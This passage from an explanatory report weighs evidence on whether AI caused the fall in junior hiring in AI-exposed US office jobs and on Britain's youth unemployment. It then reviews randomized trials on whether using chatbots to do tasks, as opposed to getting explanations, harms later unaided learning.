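This could explain why most of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities in Quinnipiac's March poll, while most of those in work were not worried about their own jobs.

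A gap in employment can also widen even if AI's effect on hiring doesn't get stronger. If the firm keeps hiring 20 people a year, and 30 percent of its juniors still leave or move up each year, it will have 83 juniors after the second year and 78 after the third. The gap could therefore have grown from 15 to 19 percent because of an earlier fall in hiring that never reversed.

### Other explanations for the fall

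When ChatGPT appeared, American interest rates had been rising since March 2022, technology firms were ending a hiring boom, and remote work had changed many offices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms with records back to 2018 to test whether these changes, rather than AI, could explain the result. The table shows how far the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell behind that of the least exposed between November 2022 and June 2026. The margins of error are calculated from the study's standard errors.

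| Factors allowed for | Gap in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Remote work, by whether the job can be done at home | −17.3 | ±7.8 |
| Remote work, by how often job adverts offer it | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Education | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| Interest rates, remote work in adverts and education | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. They matter most in occupations such as construction, where AI exposure is low, so they should have hurt the comparison group more. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mainly captures goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect on office work.

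The end of the technology boom isn't enough either. The estimate hardly changes without computer occupations and shrinks only slightly without technology firms.

The wider pandemic boom explains part of the longer decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall cancelled the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 took exposed jobs well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, which the end of a temporary boom would not normally do. However, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026) documents a decline that began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Whatever was already hurting these occupations may have continued.

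#### Remote work and education

Remote work is harder to rule out than the table suggests. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults*, some reports link remote work to employers being less willing to train inexperienced staff. *The Broken Ladder*, a 2026 paper by Lambert and Schindler, found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker after allowing for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with ADP's records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls, and they defined "junior" differently. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

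Education matters most. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, and the margin of error then includes zero. Employers may want fewer new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disruption to their education during the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may compete with graduates because of their education. It is good at applying knowledge learned from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn through experience. In that case, allowing for education removes some of AI's effect from the estimate.

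Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees. Among these, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, so education can't be the whole explanation. But a cautious estimate of the gap would be closer to 9 points than to 18.

#### Signs that point to AI

The study's best evidence that AI is a cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, classifies requests to Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the chatbot. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users tended to hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly worked with Claude. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the scale for handing tasks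 over, which is roughly a typical difference between occupations. It was about 4 points lower among 26- to 30-year-olds and less than one point lower among people aged 50 and over.

Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. But the evidence is still indirect, because tasks that are easy to give to a chatbot may also be easy to send to a contractor abroad or automate with ordinary software.

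Employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most in the states with the highest Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, where it dropped by about 19 percent among young workers. Those states could differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

### Whether the gap exists outside ADP's records

The firms in the study are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in ADP's records, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error of about ±3.3. Changes to the survey's weighting account for some of the difference. Without weights, its gap is 4.7 points.

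The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. The fall in office work therefore looks real, but applying the 19 percent figure to the whole American economy would probably exaggerate the effect.

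Tucker, a researcher at the US Census Bureau, used government employment records and also found lower hiring of young workers in AI-exposed industries, which supports the direction of the result.

Young people might instead have moved to small new businesses, which ADP's sample covers poorly. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) mentions a Harvard study in which startups built around AI hired fewer junior staff and more experienced staff. This makes a move less likely, at least to that small group of firms.

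### Firms that adopted AI

AI exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it. In a 2025 Harvard study, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job adverts to examine actual adoption. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that they found junior employment fell relative to senior employment within firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. The payroll study reached much the same result with different data and a different way of identifying AI's influence.

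But firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that already planned to employ fewer beginners may be more likely to adopt it, and would then show the same pattern even if AI had no effect. Employers may also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. A comparison based on current use might miss this effect of AI.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* also describes the objection that a general hiring slowdown could look like AI replacing beginners. A 22-year-old graduate needs to find a job, while most 45-year-olds already have one, so a slowdown hurts the young more even if employers treat all ages alike. It could also hurt jobs exposed to AI more than others, because many of them require a degree and people enter them later. Young people in other jobs often started at 18 and were employed before they reached the 22 to 25 age band.

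This is probably part of the explanation, since hiring has slowed across the American economy. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where the difference in starting age should matter less.

### Graduates and white-collar jobs

The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

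This can be consistent with the payroll study, in which base pay changed little with either age or AI exposure. The salary for a junior office job can stay the same while fewer graduates get one, and those who take worse-paid jobs instead earn less.

Unemployment is also a poor measure of the damage to graduates' career prospects, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. Among American graduates under 29, the unemployment rate rose only from 3.1 percent before the pandemic to 3.7 percent since 2022, according to Axios.

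A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, looks more broadly at white-collar employment. Its main result, as summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers never hired the missing workers.

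The 1.5 million figure assumes that growth would have continued at its earlier pace. It is not a count of jobs that AI eliminated, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The end of the boom could explain a fall back to the old trend, but it is a less convincing explanation for a fall to almost 5 percent below that trend, unless employers overcorrected.

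Job adverts relate more closely to young people's worry. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of adverts in industries where AI use is widespread was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. The fall is modest, and the average includes the boom years of 2021 and 2022, when firms may have been unusually willing to take beginners. But a drop in hiring that affected every level equally wouldn't reduce the entry-level share.

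The best-supported finding across these studies is that American employers have become less willing to hire beginners for office jobs exposed to AI. The size of the decline and AI's role in it are much less certain.

### Britain's weak market for young workers

Young people in Britain are having trouble finding work, whatever the cause. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds reached 16.1 percent in figures published in February 2026 (Elton, 2026, *Youth unemployment soars. How to get young people into work?*). In the spring, FE News reported a youth rate of 14.7 percent, which the director of the Work Foundation, a think tank, called the highest in more than a decade.

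Things may not have improved since February, because the spring figure probably covers only 18- to 24-year-olds, whose unemployment rate was 13.7 percent in the autumn of 2025, according to FE News' *ONS Labour Market Data* (2026). If so, the rate in that age group rose by a percentage point. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, September 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 4.9 percent for people of all ages.

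Unemployment rates leave out anyone who isn't looking for work. The broader NEET count covers everyone who is not in education, employment or training. EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026) reports that 12.7 percent of 16- to 24-year-olds were NEET between July and September. The total was 22,000 lower than in the previous quarter but 17,000 higher than a year earlier. Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, quotes the economist Helen Gray, who says the number has not been higher since 2013. Britain therefore had as many NEET young people long before AI chatbots were widely used.

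Employers are also advertising fewer jobs. Vacancies fell from 734,000 in late 2025 to 705,000 between February and April 2026, the lowest level in five years, and they were still falling in November. These totals cover every kind of job, so they don't show whether vacancies for graduates fell faster than the rest.

#### Pubs, shops and the cost of hiring

The kinds of jobs Britain is losing suggest that AI isn't the main cause of its youth unemployment. Hospitality and retail, where many young people get their first job, lost 140,000 jobs in the past year, though AI can't do physical tasks such as pouring drinks or stacking shelves. In the American payroll records, young people's employment fell in the occupations exposed to AI and grew in the less exposed ones. If AI were the main cause in Britain, hospitality and retail jobs should likewise have held up better than office work.

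Employers and some economists blame the cost of staff. In April 2025 the government raised employers' National Insurance, a tax on wages, from 13.8 to 15 percent and lowered the annual pay at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000. The lower threshold makes part-time and low-paid staff more expensive. Yael Selfin, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG UK, told The Independent that hiring of younger workers was unlikely to recover soon, particularly with the minimum wage for the youngest adults due to rise 8.5 percent in April 2026. The CBI (2026), which represents employers, wrote that cost pressures on businesses were increasingly causing the job market to cool.

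The timing and the sectors fit this explanation, but neither Selfin nor the CBI offers a test like the American comparison of exposed and less exposed jobs. The CBI also has an interest in lower taxes and wage costs. The tax rise can't explain much of the trouble among workers under 21, because employers pay no National Insurance on most of their wages. Part of the problem may be a weak economy. The Work Foundation's *More jobseekers, fewer opportunities* notes that young people are among the first to suffer when the labour market weakens.

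None of this rules out a fall in junior office hiring in Britain. National totals could easily hide one, as they do in the United States, where overall employment grew while young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fell. Klein Teeselink's 2025 paper *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* studies the question for Britain. Researchers would need regular figures on hiring by age and occupation to settle it, so they could compare a 22-year-old seeking a junior office job with one seeking bar work.

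The 18- to 24-year-olds in Public First's August poll therefore had good reason to worry about their careers, but much of the difficulty they faced probably had little to do with AI. Students applying for office jobs may be more justified in blaming AI than school leavers who can't find shop work, but the poll's finding on career prospects does not distinguish between these two groups.

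## Experiments on learning: does AI weaken independent thinking?

Experiments partly support the worry that AI weakens independent thinking. People who let AI do a task for them tend to do worse when they later have to work without it. But students who ask AI to explain things often learn as much as students who don't use it, and sometimes more. No trial shows that AI affects 18- to 24-year-olds more than other people.

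The worry could mean at least three things. AI may do work that people would otherwise have learned from. People may accept its answers without checking them. Or people who consult the same few chatbots may come to have more similar ideas. Most experiments test the first, and there is less evidence on the other two.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, as when someone writes a shopping list or uses a calculator. Neither does much harm. Offloading becomes a problem when the task would have taught the person a skill they need later. A useful experiment therefore has to take AI away at the end and test what people can do without it.

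### Trials in which people learned less

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute maths sessions. The researchers randomly assigned the classes to three groups. One practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT; another used GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints instead of answers; and the third had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

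Practice scores were 48 percent higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had practised without it, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them.

The 17 percent is a relative fall. Figures in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) imply a drop of about five points on a 100-point exam, from an average of about 31. The paper converts the fall to 0.19 standard deviations (SD), a unit that allows comparison between tests. A loss of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

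Pupils who used GPT Tutor avoided the harm. Their practice scores more than doubled, but they learned no more than pupils with textbooks. Marks for work done with AI are therefore a poor guide to what a student knows.

A much smaller trial found a larger loss among adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. In a quiz afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

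The loss was 0.74 standard deviations, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error of about ±0.56, because each group had only 26 people. The researchers told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so they had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a real job. The study came from a research programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious interest in finding this result.

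*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems. The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers.

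The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before AI became available. People who had used AI then solved 71 percent of the final fraction problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 77 percent. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 percent.

Part of the loss may have come from reduced effort, since pay did not depend on correct answers and participants could skip any problem. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8 percent of the final problems and the comparison group skipped 1 percent. Hidden AI use is another possible source of error. In two early pilots of the programming trial, 25 to 35 percent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. Liu and colleagues also relied on online participants to follow a request not to use AI.

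### Trials that found gains or no difference

Contractor and Reyes ran the trial whose participants were closest in age to the age group in the August poll. The 211 participants, students at Middlebury College in the United States, were 20 years old on average. Each had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers chose at random which students could use AI, and staff watched the students work. About 70 percent of those allowed to use AI did so.

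On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been free to use it scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead. They also wrote somewhat better essays at the second session, when nobody had AI.

These gains are less certain than they look. More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and leaving out everyone who did so cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but the gain there is just within the margin of error of about ±4 points, so it could be zero. The trial also fixed the time available, whereas in ordinary coursework a student who finishes early with AI may stop studying.

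Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other trials that tested people without AI. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. Some of the largest gains came from small trials with medical and dental students, and journals may be more likely to publish small trials when the results are striking.

But some larger trials found gains. Google's LearnLM team randomly chose which of 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone would use its Gemini chatbot in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils in those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a final test taken without AI. In a Nigerian trial with 759 secondary school students, practising English with a chatbot raised scores by 0.24 standard deviations.

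Two European trials with university students found no clear effect on learning. At the University of Nottingham, 572 students studied Esperanto for a little over half an hour, some of them with ChatGPT, and the groups did about equally well on the exam. At the Technical University of Munich, programming students did better on an exercise with AI but learned no more from it.

AI can also compare well with a human teacher. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American postgraduate entrance test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent, which the researchers defined as differing by less than 0.25 standard deviations. Students in an American physics course learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than in active classroom sessions, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring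 for Business Education* (2026).

The most worrying result for universities comes from *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, in which Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The trial put a specially built tutor into real courses, where it drew on materials chosen by each instructor. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD in comparisons between sections of the same course, and by 0.29 SD across all courses. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 SD.

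The researchers assigned the tutor by instructor, and only 30 instructors took part, so a few unusual teachers or strict graders could have affected the result. Students without the tutor could presumably still use ChatGPT, so the trial tested the effect of adding a course tutor, not of having AI at all. But it covered a whole semester of ordinary study, unlike the laboratory experiments. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts a college trial that had this outcome with another trial by the same researcher, in which a little AI maths practice may have helped struggling middle school pupils.

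The next table gives the main results in SD. A minus sign means that people with AI did worse.

| Trial | Participants and type of AI | Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | School pupils, ordinary chatbot | Exam without AI | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues | School pupils, chatbot giving hints | Exam without AI | −0.01 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers, coding assistant | Quiz without AI | −0.74 |
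| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Adults, chatbot | Fractions without AI | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Adults, chatbot | Reading without AI | −0.42 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates, ordinary chatbot | Test without AI, same day | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates, ordinary chatbot | Test without AI, a week later | +0.21 |
| LearnLM, Sierra Leone | School pupils, Gemini in lessons | Test without AI | +0.26 |
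| Nottingham | University students, ordinary chatbot | Exam without AI | +0.04 |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Undergraduates, course tutor | Final course grades | −0.29 to −0.37 |

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Much of the disagreement between trials probably comes from how people used AI. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that gave everyone the same AI model but randomly steered some people towards using it to learn, for example by making it withhold answers or by requiring them to take notes. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, the steered group scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The other two, at Nottingham and Munich, found no benefit. At Nottingham, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but didn't improve their exam scores.

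Extra structure may also help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 middle school students practising maths. Requiring students to get three answers right in a row did not by itself improve their scores on a later test. Adding an AI tutor to that routine produced small signs of a gain, mainly on material they had practised.

In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people in the AI group chose how to use it. The 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. All three groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

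Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and found a similar split. Four people who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Two people had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code, and they averaged 86 percent. Four others who kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors did worst, at 24 percent, and were the slowest.

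These groups are tiny, and people who ask for explanations may be more interested in the subject. A result from Middlebury has the same problem. Students there who had AI write their first essay got much higher marks for it but lost the whole advantage a week later, and only about six students used AI purely in this way. The pattern is believable because it agrees with most of the experiments that assigned people at random.

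### The MIT study of brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It used scalp sensors (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

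They also reported that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it. But only 18 people took part in that last session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Even with two equal groups of nine, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about ±0.9 standard deviations, larger than almost any effect in the trials of learning.

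Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reported results. They also question whether other researchers could reproduce the analysis.

The recordings would be hard to interpret even without these problems. Someone who lets ChatGPT write an essay has less to do, so weaker brain activity during the task doesn't show that the person has become worse at thinking. The difficulty in recalling the essay is more relevant to learning, though people remember less of a text they didn't write.

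### Whether people check AI's answers

The main trials did not directly measure how often people checked what AI told them. Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes closest, because some of its questions tested whether people could find errors in code, a skill programmers need to check code written by AI. The gap between the group with an AI assistant and the group without one was biggest on those questions. People with the assistant typically met one error during the tasks, compared with three for the others, so they had less practice at fixing mistakes.

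People often cite two weaker studies on this point. In 2025, Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information. The workers reported putting less mental effort into their tasks when they used generative AI. This could mean that they checked less or that AI had taken over the dull parts.

Self-reports are also unreliable on this subject, because people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their thinking. At Middlebury, access to AI raised students' test scores but not their ratings of their own knowledge. Students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, but the estimated effect was 3.9 points.

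The other study, by Gerlich in 2025, covered 666 people. Those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking, and *PAUSE* reports that the link was strongest among younger users. Gerlich's analysis suggested that cognitive offloading explained the link. The study is the most direct published support for the idea that young people are especially affected, but it found only a correlation.

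Age alone could produce such a link, much as wealth could produce an age gap in optimism. If older people scored higher for other reasons and also used AI less, heavier users would score lower even if AI had no effect. Weak critical thinking could also cause heavy AI use, since a student who dislikes difficult thinking may hand more of it to AI. Random assignment avoids both problems because the groups differ only by chance before anyone uses AI.

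### Whether people's ideas become more alike

Whether AI weakens independent thinking seems to depend on the task. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI's suggestions made individual stories better but also more similar to one another.

Contractor and Reyes found no such effect in their students' essays. They used software to score how similar the essays were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. Essays written without access to AI averaged 0.788, and access raised this by 0.003, with a margin of error of about ±0.014. Giving students a different question on the same topic changed the score by about 0.07, so any effect of AI was probably less than a quarter as large. But these were factual essays with a shared reading, which left less room for original ideas than a short story would.

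In August 2026, OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* reported on a trial with researchers at Bocconi University in Italy that assessed the originality of students' work as well as its quality. Among more than 1,000 students, access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning each improved work on a real-world assignment, in different ways. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, which covers only the assignment and not what students could do later without ChatGPT.

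### How long the effects last

Few trials tested people more than a week later. Liu and colleagues tested their participants within minutes, so the losses they found might have disappeared by the next day. The gain at Middlebury was smaller after a week, though the drop could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed a lasting loss of knowledge.

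*PAUSE* also describes a study of 3.2 million exercises that students completed on a teaching platform over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve, and later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. This is useful evidence about ordinary study, but students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and other changes in those years could have contributed to the results.

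*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined many earlier studies, found no significant difference between short and long periods of AI use. That is weak evidence about whether the effects last after people stop using it. None of these trials shows what happens to someone who relies on AI throughout school and university.

### Whether 18 to 24 year olds are more affected

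Trials with students of about this age had mixed results. AI helped at Middlebury, made little difference at Nottingham and Munich, and apparently lowered grades in Maryland. Losses also appeared among Turkish teenagers and among programmers mostly aged 25 to 35, so the losses are not specific to one age group.

Comparing separate trials can't settle the question, because the tasks and AI tools differed as well as the ages. Researchers would need to give younger and older adults the same task, randomly choose who in each age group could use AI, and compare AI's effect in the two groups. That would take a large sample, because detecting a difference in effect between two age groups requires about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

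Experience may matter more than age. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 trial by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If beginners generally gain less from AI, young adults would be at a disadvantage because more of them are beginners. But in Shen and Tamkin's results, programmers with AI scored lower at every level of experience.

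Family background may matter too. In Maryland, the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to go to university as among other students.

Young adults often think AI both helps and harms their learning. When Contractor and Reyes asked their students to describe in their own words how AI affects learning, 43 percent mentioned using it as a shortcut and 40 percent mentioned its explanations. Among those who named any effect on learning, 69 percent named both a benefit and a harm. The students all attended one selective college and had just taken part in a study of learning, but their answers show that young people can raise the worry that AI harms learning without choosing it from a list.
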